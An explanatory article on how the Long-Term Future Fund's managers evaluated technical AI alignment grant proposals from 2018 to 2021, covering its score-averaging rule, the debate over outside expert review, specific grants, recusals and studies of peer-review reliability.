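# Outside technical advisers and alignment grants at the Long-Term Future Fund

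## How the fund decides, and the 2018 dispute over expert review

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is a donor-supported fund that makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, chiefly from artificial intelligence. It is one of the EA Funds, a set of pooled donation funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of its grants pay for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A small committee of fund managers, who mostly work on it part-time, chooses which applications to fund. Since 2018, the managers and their critics have argued about how such a group can tell a good technical proposal from a bad one.

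### Managers, advisers and applicants

In a public question-and-answer session in December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) listed five volunteer managers: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Bergal, who became chair the following February, recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund then ran three grant rounds a year, each with about 50 applications and about $450,000 to give away. Its stated remit covered pandemics as well as AI, but a commenter who reviewed its past grants during the session found that AI had received over half the money and pandemics only $114,000, in five grants.

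The typical grant is small and goes to an individual. All but one of the November 2020 grants went to individuals. Habryka said he preferred this because Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many private donors disliked giving to people without charitable status because they could not deduct the gift from tax. The managers also had wide networks and could quickly gather references on someone with no established record. Habryka thought the committee was better at judging people and small teams than organisations.

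Many of these grants paid for people from other fields to retrain, so there was often little alignment work to review. Bergal said she did not expect newcomers to have a record in AI safety. She considered their credentials and references, whether their earlier work was impressive by the standards of their own field, whether the proposal showed an understanding of the topic, and her own impression after talking to them. Her bar was lower for them than for someone she already knew who was proposing a specific piece of research.

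Two kinds of advisers help the managers. Listed advisers are people the fund names publicly, who give general advice but are not managers. In 2020 these were Nick Beckstead and Nicole Ross, with occasional advice from Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds. Outside technical advisers are researchers whom a manager asks about a particular proposal or applicant, and they are usually not listed anywhere. A listed adviser need not be a technical specialist. For example, a later EA Funds team page lists Catherine Low of the Centre for Effective Altruism as an adviser to the LTFF, the animal welfare fund and the infrastructure fund. An adviser's name on a team page is therefore not evidence that anyone outside the committee read the technical proposals.

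### The scoring rule

As of December 2020, managers scored applications from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact. The average score determined whether an application was funded, with a threshold of 2.5. The managers considered applications scoring 2.0 or higher to be good, though one of them cautioned that scores from different rounds were not directly comparable.

Suppose five managers score an alignment proposal at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The average is 2.4, and the application fails. One of the managers who gave it a 2 then asks a researcher outside the fund, who thinks the method is sound, and the manager raises their score to 4. The average is now 2.8, and the application passes.

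The researcher in this example has no vote. If the manager had stayed at 2, the researcher's opinion would not have affected the average, however expert it was. If the manager had shared it and all five managers had raised their scores by one point, the average would have risen by a full point. A sceptical outsider can also cause an application to fail. If all five managers give a 3 and the outsider persuades one to drop to 0, the average falls from 3.0 to 2.4 and the application fails, even though the other four still favour it.

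Averaging also takes into account how strongly managers feel. Two scores of 5 and three of 1 average 2.6, so two enthusiasts can get a grant approved that the other three would have turned down. One reply in the 2020 session described this as a merit and called the mechanism near-optimal. It is useful for technical proposals because the one manager who understands the work, or who has talked to someone who does, can give it a high score, though that manager can also be enthusiastic and wrong.

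The ARM Fund, a later fund for AI risk that came out of the LTFF's team, kept the LTFF's scoring scale. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, one manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and scores it, and the others read that assessment before giving their own scores. The threshold is likely between 2.5 and 3. In a process like this, the first manager can pass an outside opinion on to the whole committee in the assessment, or leave it out. The ARM Fund also sends approved grants to further reviewers, but mainly for questions such as charity law.

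### Dunja's question and Fallshaw's answer

The committee dates from the autumn of 2018, when the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that ran EA Funds, replaced single managers with teams at several of its funds. Matt Fallshaw chaired the new LTFF team, whose other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. The listed advisers were Nick Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer. The charity hoped that teams would put more total effort into each grant, publish fuller write-ups, bring in more perspectives and personal networks, and train more people in grantmaking. It did not list technical judgement among the benefits. The LTFF team had not yet settled on a voting method and was considering approval voting, in which members mark every option they find acceptable.

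Dunja, an academic in the philosophy of science, commented on the announcement to ask how the team planned to evaluate research grants. She asked what qualified its members to do this and, if they were not qualified, which experts they would invite. She could not tell from the biographies which members were experts in any field of research, or what record showed their expertise.

Fallshaw replied that he was not sure what would count as a qualification. He had followed the field for more than ten years. He had advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research non-profit, served on its board from 2014 until recently, and still spent nearly half his time on its projects. He had chosen the team for its intelligence, knowledge and connections, among other things. He wrote that the managers "absolutely do intend to consult with experts" when they felt they did not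 know enough to assess a grant. They would consult both the listed advisers and outside experts chosen to suit each grant.

This promise leaves consultation to the managers' discretion and sets up no programme of review. Fallshaw's credentials were also those of a well-connected supporter of the field, with ties to likely applicants such as MIRI, which received a grant in the team's first round that November.

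Dunja was not satisfied, and her second comment is the fullest statement of the case for expert review in the fund's early history. She drew an analogy with medicine, where nobody would fund a vaccine project just because they liked the idea of the vaccine. A funder has to ask whether the proposed methods can achieve the stated goal, what the team will do when it hits an obstacle, and which other methods it could fall back on. The funder also has to ask how the project fits with existing research, because the applicants may have overlooked an important method, or another group may already be doing work similar enough that the two should combine. Dunja argued that only people active in medical research can answer these questions, and she saw no reason why AI or philosophy should be different.

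She therefore thought that enthusiasm, wide reading and experience in running non-profits were not enough, and that the listed advisers did not supply the missing expertise. Beckstead had a doctorate in philosophy, which did not make him an expert on AI, and Vollmer's background was in medicine, economics and charity evaluation. She suspected that funders in this area mostly judged applicants by how trustworthy and keen they seemed and how hard they were willing to work. She thought the only responsible way to award research grants was to have expert researchers evaluate each submitted project.

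Another commenter objected that the field had no settled credentials, since universities do not offer doctorates in "Safeguarding the Long-Term Future". Dunja answered that the relevant expertise depends on the project. A proposal in some branch of AI needs reviewers from that branch, one in ethics needs ethicists, and an interdisciplinary one needs reviewers from each field involved. She argued that no fixed committee could be competent in all these areas, so a committee should be good at choosing reviewers, as journal editors are. She added that it could still weed out weak applications itself, ideally with some research experience among its members.

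By this point the two sides agreed on more than the tone of the thread suggests. Both accepted that the managers could not judge everything and that outsiders should sometimes help, but they differed over who should decide when help was necessary. Fallshaw left that to the managers' own sense of their limits, though people who lack expertise in a subject often have trouble noticing that they lack it. Dunja's rule of sending out every serious research proposal would spare the managers that judgement, but it would require a great deal of reviewing.

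Her reply about credentials works less well for alignment than for ethics. Alignment is a small field, so many of the people closest to a proposal are likely to know the applicant or want money from the same fund. Researchers in neighbouring parts of machine learning may doubt that the problem is worth working on. Dunja anticipated this doubt and suggested asking reviewers narrow questions about method, to keep their views of the topic out of the review. She added that research meant to have an impact would eventually have to persuade academics, so researchers might as well hear their objections early.

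But answering narrow questions about method doesn't settle whether the project matters. Bergal said in 2020 that, after setting aside the obvious misfits, she mostly rejected applications because the project would not be valuable enough for the long-term future even if the applicant carried it out well. Doubts about execution came second. That counts somewhat against Dunja's view, because a specialist in, say, reinforcement learning has no special authority on the long-term future. But her point still has some force, because Bergal's more specific reasons included that the applicant's approach was a poor way to learn about the question and that the real bottleneck was elsewhere. Those are judgements about feasibility and the state of the field, which Dunja thought only researchers could make.

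Fallshaw did not respond to the second comment. The team made its first grants, totaling $95,500, on 29 November 2018. *November 2018* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) explained that the team had run a very short application process to finish before the giving season. Such a short round was a poor first test of any plan to consult experts. At another question-and-answer session that December, hosted by the Long-Term Future Fund (2018), one manager said the team would have liked more time to look into several of the applications.

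In the same session, Habryka described a method quite unlike Dunja's, which he called "model-driven granting". He planned to recommend a grant only if his own understanding of the world led him to expect the plan to work, however competent the applicant, and he would not score projects on a rubric. He allowed exceptions for people with a good record who needed some slack, and for rewarding work already done. He accepted that he would need a lot of time to understand what applicants were trying to do. He had spent about 12 hours on investigations for the first round and expected to settle at three or four hours a week. Another manager said they took broadly the same approach.

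When a manager called the committee the "expert team", a commenter asked what the phrase meant and why the committee's members thought they would run the fund as well as someone with a doctorate in AI, biosecurity or nuclear security. The commenter recalled the earlier challenge and admitted having had no good answer to it. None of the managers replied. Fallshaw left the team in mid-2019 and Wage took over as chair, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019). A round of grants in April 2019 had already reopened the argument.

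### How well expert review works elsewhere

Academic funders already do what Dunja asked for, and their reviewers often disagree. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured agreement partly by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. A value of 0.75 counts as good, and the funders' averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Earlier studies elsewhere had found values of 0.17 to 0.37 for single reviewers. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, or 300 to 750 reviews for a round of 50 applications. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected hand-picked subject experts to agree more than general panel members, but the experts agreed slightly less. *The Influence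 of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and that expertise made no difference. However, *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several of the lowest published figures come from studies of only a narrow band of applications, and *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement in a European Union scheme that usually gave each proposal three experts.

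*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study of whether review scores predict results. Across 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, found that nearly all of this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Across the whole top fifth, where funders usually set their cutoff, scores did barely better than chance (0.54 on a measure where chance is 0.5). The LTFF accepted roughly 15–30% of the applications that were not obvious rejections, so its own cutoff may well fall where scores are similarly uninformative. Citations and patents are a crude measure of what the fund wants, and none of these studies compared specialists with a committee of generalists,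 so they don't support the idea that the managers could do just as well alone. They do suggest that a single outside opinion is an unreliable basis for a grant, and that reviewers are more dependable at spotting weak proposals than at choosing between good ones.

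## Technical grants in 2019 and 2020, and the criticism of them

The committee's second round, in April 2019, was about ten times the size of its first. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived partway through, and the managers reopened applications for two weeks in response. They received almost 100 applications and recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism still had to check that it could legally make the grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout report lists a lower total of $875,150 for 21 recipients.

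### Who recommended the technical grants, and why

About a quarter of the recommended money, $230,000, was for technical alignment research or for people preparing to do it. Most of the rest was for forecasting, strategy research, rationality training, outreach and events. The manager keenest on a grant usually wrote it up, and the write-ups that the Long-Term Future Fund published give these reasons for the technical ones:

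| Recipient | Amount | Written up by | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | Oliver Habryka | His way of working; endorsements from unnamed alignment researchers |
| Nikhil Kunapuli | $30,000 | Alex Zhu | Zhu's own view of the research; conversations with him |
| Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | Alex Zhu | Zhu's own view of the research; conversations with him (the two had co-founded a company) |
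| David Girardo | $30,000 | Alex Zhu | Zhu's own view of the research; conversations with him; a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher |
| Orpheus Lummis (self-study) | $10,000 | Oliver Habryka | A successful earlier event; positive reviews that Habryka had not had time to look into |
| MIRI | $50,000 | Oliver Habryka | Past results, the quality of its staff, and the support of other funders |
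| Ought, an alignment non-profit | $50,000 | Matt Wage | An interesting approach and a strong team |

Turner, a doctoral student in computer science, was working on impact measures, which are equations for how much an AI system changes its surroundings. They might keep a machine told to make paperclips from making more than a few thousand. Habryka admired Turner for working through many mathematics textbooks in public, asking for feedback early and quickly producing new ideas. But Habryka's inside view, the fund's term for a judgement based on one's own understanding of the work, was that impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment. Various researchers he had talked to agreed. Others whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's work, and Habryka wrote that without their endorsement he would probably not have recommended the grant,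 or at least not one that large. He did not spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view.

This is the round's clearest case of outside technical advice deciding a grant. It also departs from the rule Habryka had described four months earlier, which was to recommend a plan only if his own understanding led him to expect it to work. The consultation was informal. Habryka did not name the researchers, say how many he had asked or give their reasons, so a reader can't tell why the enthusiasts outweighed the sceptics. Because the researchers disagreed, Habryka still had to decide which of them to believe, even though he doubted his own judgement of the subject.

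Zhu justified each of his three grants by saying that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the applicant. All three applicants were doing what he called deconfusion research, which tries to make vague concepts clear enough to reason about. Kunapuli was studying ecosystems and evolution for ideas about how a system can explore safely and cope with unfamiliar conditions. Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent, based on its architecture and training. Girardo was using type theory, category theory, differential geometry and neuroscience to find the basic concepts needed to represent layered abstractions. In his write-ups, Zhu explained why these problems matter more fully than why the methods should work, which was the question Dunja had wanted reviewers to ask first in 2018.

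Zhu added that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of all three people's work. This would be outside technical review, but it would come after the work was finished, too late to inform the funding decision. He did not name the assessors or explain what would follow from a poor assessment. MIRI also received a grant in the same round, and the committee's chair, Matt Fallshaw, had long-standing ties to MIRI.

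In MIRI's case, Habryka relied partly on what the fund calls an outside view, a judgement based on indirect signs such as reputation and endorsements. He was unsure how useful MIRI's best-known theoretical result would be, but he was reassured by MIRI's many funders and by its advisers, who included the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

The voting procedure made it possible to fund a grant that only one manager strongly supported. Habryka explained in the comments that the managers first scored every application in a shared spreadsheet, which also had columns for the two listed advisers. Some managers felt that this favoured grants everyone vaguely liked but nobody was excited about, so the committee instead let each manager allocate 15% of the budget mostly at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed the grant. If the budget was the size of the round, 15% was about $138,000, more than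 enough for Zhu's three grants. In the end, the change only added one grant and removed another, and Habryka said that almost every grant had at least two fairly strong supporters. He did not name them, so it is unclear whether anyone else on the committee had formed a view of the research Zhu recommended.

### What the critics objected to

Most of the criticism had little to do with alignment research. Commenters often criticized a $28,000 grant to give mathematics olympiad contestants copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction meant to teach scientific thinking. One argued that the grant fell far short of effective altruism's standards of evidence, that the copies cost $43 each while cheaper books explained effective altruism directly, and that olympiad winners could already reason well. Others worried that some readers would find the book off-putting. Commenters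 also asked why the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, should get $150,000 without conditions when Habryka himself had so many doubts about its future. Another commenter asked whether a fund for the long-term future should be supporting people after burnout.

Other objections concerned personal ties. Habryka lived in the same group house as one recipient, Connor Flexman, which he disclosed in the write-up. Some critics thought managers should recuse themselves from grants to friends. One commenter wanted a fund where living near a manager, or otherwise knowing one, was not a key part of getting a grant. Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 recipients he had written up. But he said that second-hand connections mattered a good deal, as did referrals from people the managers trusted and good judgement shown in public discussions.

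This complaint bears more directly on technical judgement, because the managers were partly relying on personal knowledge of applicants instead of review. Habryka admitted that he had turned down some plans that seemed good because he could not assess the applicants without spending a lot of time. He estimated that properly checking someone the managers did not know took at least five more hours, and often ten, and he expected the average grant made without such a check to do more harm than good. Another commenter suggested judging proposals blind, on their quality alone, if the managers had no time to vet the applicants. Decisions would then have depended entirely on the managers' reading of the research, which Habryka had just said he could not fully trust in Turner's case.

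One commenter, who had at least skimmed all of the roughly 180 comments posted by then, listed the grants about which several people had raised doubts that remained unresolved. There were four, worth $138,000: the book giveaway, $70,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus, and two grants totalling $40,000 to people without a specific project, probably Flexman and Lauren Lee, the recipient recovering from burnout. None was for technical alignment research, so by that count nobody had shown that the managers misjudged a technical proposal. This is only weak evidence that the technical grants were good, because few forum readers could have assessed a research agenda built on category theory, and the write-ups contained little to assess.

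The closest thing to a dispute over research judgement came from ALLFED, a rejected applicant that studies how to feed people after a global disaster. It had asked for money to research ways of coping if a catastrophe knocked out electricity or industry. Its representative pointed to a model that gave more than 95% confidence that such work was more cost-effective than further spending on AI safety. Habryka answered that he thought civilisational collapse was less important than the areas he usually funded, and that he had reservations about the organisation. The representative then cited a survey in which eight researchers on global catastrophes estimated the value of ALLFED's related work on food. Their estimates varied by nearly a factor of 10,000. Such a divided panel would have given the fund little guidance, and the dispute was in any case about priorities, not whether the proposed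 methods would work.

### Second thoughts in 2020

By December 2020, the people involved were more willing to say that some of the grants had been mistakes. In the Long-Term Future Fund's question-and-answer session that month, Vollmer, by then head of EA Funds, wrote that he thought some of the April 2019 grants "weren't good" and that some, though not all, of the community's criticism had been correct. He would not identify the grants, because public criticism might hurt the recipients and he believed the fund's later improvements would prevent similar mistakes. It is therefore unclear from his comments whether any of those grants were technical. On conflicts of interest, he said that donors had suspected some where none existed or where the fund had handled them properly, and he could recall one that it may have handled badly.

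A commenter called Linch came to view the same round more favourably. He wrote that if he had ranked the most suspicious-looking grants in April 2019, the list would have included quite a few that he now thought were good. He held this with moderate confidence, warned that his memory was imperfect and named no grants. He concluded that moderately informed donors were badly placed to judge the fund's choices quickly. Hardly any of the 2020 grants looked wrong to him, which worried him because it suggested that the managers were choosing grants that would seem sensible to outsiders and passing over better ones that were harder to explain.

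Habryka agreed that there had been pressure towards lower-risk grants. He thought this pressure had reduced the fund's expected value "by a lot", and it was one reason he had become less involved. He called Zhu's departure from the committee an especially great loss in this respect. Zhu had recommended three of the four $30,000 technical grants largely on his own judgement, the style of grantmaking that outsiders had found hardest to check.

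Adam Gleave, who had joined the committee since 2019, saw more value in grants that donors could understand. He argued that accountability usually makes organisations work better, and that donors who know less than the managers will reasonably give less to a fund that can't explain its grants. He also said he would vote much the same way with his own money, but that he was much more careful about conflicts of interest with the fund's. When a grant took a lot of context to understand, the managers sometimes recommended it to a private donor instead.

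### How managers judged technical applicants in 2020

According to *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020), Gleave, an AI researcher, and Asya Bergal became managers to add expertise in AI safety after Zhu left. Of the two listed advisers, Beckstead was a philosopher by training and Nicole Ross had worked on another grants programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The fund therefore relied on the committee itself for technical knowledge unless it consulted other people. One manager said they particularly liked grants in areas where a manager was an expert, because the fund could evaluate those better than other donors.

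In a later reply in the Long-Term Future Fund session, Bergal said she had a lower bar for people moving into alignment from other fields because a newcomer who turned out to be good might go on to a whole career of useful research. She also relied on references, and had rejected projects that would be good only if done exceptionally well when the applicant had no record in the area and nobody whose judgement she trusted could vouch for them.

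Bergal described a different test for the research itself. She was willing to fund any AI safety work that she thought "a sufficiently large subset of smart researchers" would find promising. The test depends on researchers' opinions, but no researcher has to read the proposal. The manager decides which researchers count, predicts what they would think and judges whether enough of them would approve. Bergal could base that prediction on published work, what researchers had told her about similar projects or a direct question about the applicant, and she did not have to record which under this test.

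Turner's 2019 grant would probably have passed the test, which requires only a large enough group of supporters and allows for sceptics like Habryka. That suits a field where researchers disagree about which approaches are worth pursuing. The test works less well for an agenda like Girardo's, which few researchers would have known about. His write-up cites one supporter at MIRI, and a manager would have had to guess what other researchers thought. A manager using the test can also mistake their acquaintances' views for the field's, and nobody else can spot the error without a written review.

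Bergal called this approach "fairly unopinionated" and could imagine becoming more selective. She said she would be unlikely to fund speculative work on other routes to very advanced AI if she were certain that it was coming soon and would look like large neural networks. Gleave already set a somewhat higher bar for independent researchers, because he suspected that most of them would be more productive in an organisation. Some of his colleagues thought the bad incentives in universities and companies made independent work better. An application from someone like Kunapuli could therefore do better or worse depending on which manager read it, whatever a technical reviewer thought of the method.

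### Looking back at the early grants

The managers had few records they could use to check their judgement. Recipients had to report how they spent the money, and the fund examined their work in detail if they applied for more. But Habryka said in 2020 that the managers had not made formal forecasts of how grants would turn out. A useful set of forecasts for his own organisation, LessWrong, had usually taken him five to ten hours to write. Gleave suggested using the managers' scores instead. The fund could review the grants on which the managers had disagreed most, and learn whether to back anything that one manager was excited about or to look for more agreement.

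Nuño Sempere, an outsider, made the first broad attempt to evaluate the fund's grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). He looked at the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had by then had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, who had received a grant in the April round, suggested the evaluation. Sempere searched briefly for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and judged success from what he found, without consulting many other people. He excluded five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest and evaluated the remaining 23, worth $803,650.

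He rated six grants as more successful than expected, five as successful as expected, three as less successful than hoped and three as unsuccessful. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. He summarised this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, though by his own table 48% of the grants, with 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Among the 17 grants he could judge, the share was 65%. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how the six unknown grants turned out. When he followed up on some of the recipients, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

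These figures can't show how well the committee judged technical proposals. Sempere kept most of his assessments private to spare the recipients, although he shared them with some of the managers. The two he published cover grants to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and to a community centre in Moscow. Neither grant was for technical research. A web search can establish that Miles's average audience had risen from about 20,000 views a video to 107,000, but it takes a specialist to determine whether theoretical research is sound. Sempere also did not look at rejected applications, so he could not tell whether the managers had turned away better research than they funded.

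He noticed that recipients with experience in the kind of work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. This somewhat supports judging applicants by their track record, as the managers often did, though experienced people may also be more likely to publish work that a quick search will find.

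## Alignment researchers as managers and outside checks in 2021

The fund changed its managers in early 2021, when it still had little evidence of how its technical grants had turned out. Asya Bergal became chair in February, Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka stayed, and Matt Wage and Helen Toner left. Three temporary managers joined for the spring round: Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at MIRI; Daniel Eth, a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Ozzie Gooen, who worked on forecasting.

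### The guest manager system

The Centre for Effective Altruism, still the legal home of EA Funds, filled the permanent posts at three of its funds privately, by asking managers, trustees and advisers to nominate people. Sixty-six new candidates applied. Their tests included evaluating a grant, and in most cases at least two reviewers marked the work without knowing whose it was. The organisers also used references, but worried that relying on informal ones could lead to "echo-chamber effects". Candidates recommended to them directly did substantially better on the anonymised tests than those suggested by other candidates or community members, which suggests that the organisers' network could recognise at least the kind of ability the tests measured. A former manager, commenting later on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, thought the fund had recruited from too narrow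 a pool and was sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles.

Guest managers went through a similar selection but served for only one or more rounds, under close supervision. The organisers wanted a wider range of views, a trial period for possible permanent managers, and a network of informal advisers to call on afterwards. They accepted that experienced managers would have to check the guests' recommendations and that donors would not know in advance who was deciding. Jonas Vollmer, answering questions about the appointments for EA Funds (2021), estimated that a guest would spend only about 50 hours on the fund. By the middle of the year, EA Funds listed Hubinger as a newly appointed permanent manager and Luisa Rodriguez as the next guest. Hubinger and Gleave both left later.

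Unlike an outside adviser, Hubinger could score proposals himself and had to put his name to public reasons. The fund seems to have regarded this arrangement as its main source of alignment expertise. Its managers' expertise was mostly in AI and long-term strategy, so in the March announcement the fund promised to keep seeking external advice on other risks and causes, but made no such promise for AI.

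### John Wentworth and the MIRI researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795. The managers agreed most strongly on a $35,000 grant to John Wentworth, an independent researcher who wanted to build tools for testing what he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. People use simplified concepts such as "tree", which leave out nearly everything about any particular tree. Wentworth hypothesized that such concepts reflect real structure in the world, and that other minds learning about the same world would therefore arrive at similar ones. If this also holds for the concepts involved in human values, a trained AI system might learn them without much special effort, a possibility Wentworth called "alignment by default".

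Hubinger thought that understanding abstractions would help researchers see how models work internally. He also thought that the likelihood of alignment by default mattered a great deal for the field's strategy, though he did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much about how likely it was. He would have supported the grant even if the project had not excited him, because Wentworth had done good work before and Hubinger thought such researchers should have "a sort of tenure" to pursue what interested them.

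Hubinger also considered the outside view, noting that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were all very positive about Wentworth's work and wanted it to continue. Wentworth mostly worked on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, and Hubinger thought MIRI researchers were a good reference class for judging such work.

There is a sensible case for relying on agent foundations researchers here, because the field was a small specialism with a strong base at MIRI, and a machine learning professor picked at random might not have been able to tell a real advance in it from a restatement of the problem. But these researchers are badly placed to answer someone who doubts that agent foundations is a useful approach to alignment, since they have bet their careers on it. Garrabrant and Demski were also endorsing Wentworth's work in general, and Hubinger did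 not write that either of them had read the proposal or been asked to.

He and the two men he cited also came from one research circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent advisers would be. If several advisers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of n opinions is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, three opinions are as informative as one and a half independent ones, and a hundred are slightly less informative than two. Nobody has measured ρ for MIRI researchers, and a close specialist may still be a better judge than a stranger because the specialist makes smaller errors. Still, once Hubinger had given his view, a competent reader from another research tradition would probably have added more than another colleague.

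In this case it made little difference to the outcome. Four of the six managers gave Wentworth the maximum score, one gave a lower score and one did not score the grant. On the scale the fund had used in December 2020, four 5s and a −5 would still have averaged 3, above the threshold of 2.5. The endorsements could have mattered only by helping to produce the top scores, and the managers did not explain their scores individually.

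Hubinger's expertise probably mattered more for the application from Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who was almost unknown to the managers and had little record in AI safety. Carauleanu asked for $2,491 to write about how altruism evolved in humans and what that might teach alignment researchers. Hubinger liked the idea because evolution is the only known process that has produced human-level intelligence, and he thought choosing this question showed good research taste. He also talked to Carauleanu and had some experience with Carauleanu's collaborator. A manager who could assess a stranger's idea directly had less need for the lengthy vetting that had put Habryka off such applicants in 2019, although the small sum also made the request easier to approve.

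### Four uses of outside opinion

The managers asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI, who was outside the fund, to check one alignment grant "for additional accountability" because the recipient was anonymous and readers could not look them up. Ziegler thought the grant looked "pretty solid". It gave the researcher $33,000 to work on safe exploration, learning from human preferences, and making systems cope with unfamiliar conditions. Hubinger was only moderately excited about the project, but was more impressed that the applicant would work closely with people at a large, established safety organisation. The managers also said there had been no conflicts of interest.

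Ziegler's answer gives readers some assurance that the project existed, made sense to a researcher at a leading AI company and had no obvious flaw. It does not show that the project was a better use of $33,000 than the applications the fund rejected, and his two words of praise don't show which parts he examined or what he thought might go wrong. But Ziegler had no role at the fund and put his reputation behind the grant by name, which the unnamed endorsers of 2019 had not done. The fund did not make this practice a rule. In December 2021 it reported a $90,000 anonymous grant for six months of alignment research, explained it in one sentence about the recipient's strong track record, and did not mention an outside reader.

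Michael Cohen was a much less independent source. David Reber received $3,273 to build a working demonstration of an AI agent that Cohen and his colleagues had described in theory. The agent was designed to be pessimistic about whatever it does not know. Hubinger suspected that the theoretical guarantees would break down in deep learning, because developers cannot reliably control what sort of agent they get just by adjusting the training. Dunja had wanted reviewers to raise this kind of objection to a method. Hubinger recommended the grant anyway because Cohen had a good record and was excited about the project, Reber would probably move on to more theoretical work, and the sum was small.

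Much of this came from talking to Cohen, who was going to work with Reber. Cohen was well placed to know that Reber preferred theory, but Cohen's excitement was weaker evidence because the grant would give him a collaborator to develop his own idea. Hubinger told readers about the connection so they could discount the excitement.

The fund soon relied on Cohen's opinion for a grant almost nine times as large. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported that Reber had stopped working with Cohen and that the fund was paying James Bernardi $28,320 to take over the same project. Hubinger wrote that his thinking was mostly unchanged and referred readers to his earlier reasons. Of those, only Cohen's record clearly still applied, since Reber's interest in theory was no reason to fund Bernardi. Hubinger noted Bernardi's solid engineering background but generally preferred to let Cohen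 choose his own collaborators.

In Adam Shimi's case, the managers seem to have missed an easy chance to consult an outside specialist. Shimi had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, and the fund gave him $60,000 for a year of alignment research. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations between them. One had appeared at a conference that Gleave understood to be among the best in the area, but he did not know the subject well enough to judge the papers and relied mainly on Shimi's recent AI work, including a literature review that Gleave admired. A specialist in distributed computing could have told him whether the papers were good but little noticed, or simply weak. The specialist would not have needed an opinion about AI risk and probably would not have known anyone at the fund. The answer would have been some evidence of Shimi's research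 ability, though weaker evidence of how well he would do in a new field.

Alexander Turner's third grant from the fund, again for $30,000, gives a rough test of the advice Habryka took in 2019, when other researchers' enthusiasm outweighed his own doubts about impact measures. By September 2020 he was still sceptical but "substantially more open" to the approach, and in 2021 he reported that several more researchers had found Turner's work valuable. His move towards his advisers' view is modest evidence that they had seen something he had missed. The evidence is weaker because he kept hearing from the same small field in the meantime.

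### Recusals in a small field

The people who understand an alignment proposal best often know the applicant, so an active researcher who becomes a manager brings ties to applicants onto the committee. According to the May report, one or more managers took no part in the vote or final discussion for five of the 27 grants. Those five grants were worth $263,280, about 16% of the total, and every manager except Bergal sat out at least one.

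| Grant | Amount | Managers who sat out |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | Hubinger |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | $48,000 | Gleave |
| Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk | $5,280 | Gleave and Habryka |
| Rethink Priorities, a research group | $70,000 | Eth and Gooen |
| David Manheim's project on AI risk | $80,000 | Eth and Gooen |

Eth was co-leading Manheim's project. On the podcast grant, the recusals left Bergal as the only permanent manager taking part, with the three guests.

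Hubinger had worked with Shimi since mid-2020 and spent about an hour a week mentoring him. He was probably the manager who knew Shimi's alignment research best, but he recused himself, so the final discussion lacked his knowledge. Gleave still counted the mentoring in Shimi's favour, as a source of accountability and an independent perspective. But a mentor has a stake in the student's success and may share the student's assumptions.

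CHAI is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, where Gleave was a doctoral student. The grant paid for two research engineers who were already helping its researchers run experiments. Gleave did not vote, but the other managers spoke to him early in the evaluation, and he had found the engineers' work helpful. Hubinger used this to answer his own worry that a bad engineer can be worse than none. Hardly anyone outside CHAI could have supplied the information, so it made sense to ask him. But Gleave was in effect a reference from the organisation that would benefit, and the other managers needed to take that into account when weighing his opinion.

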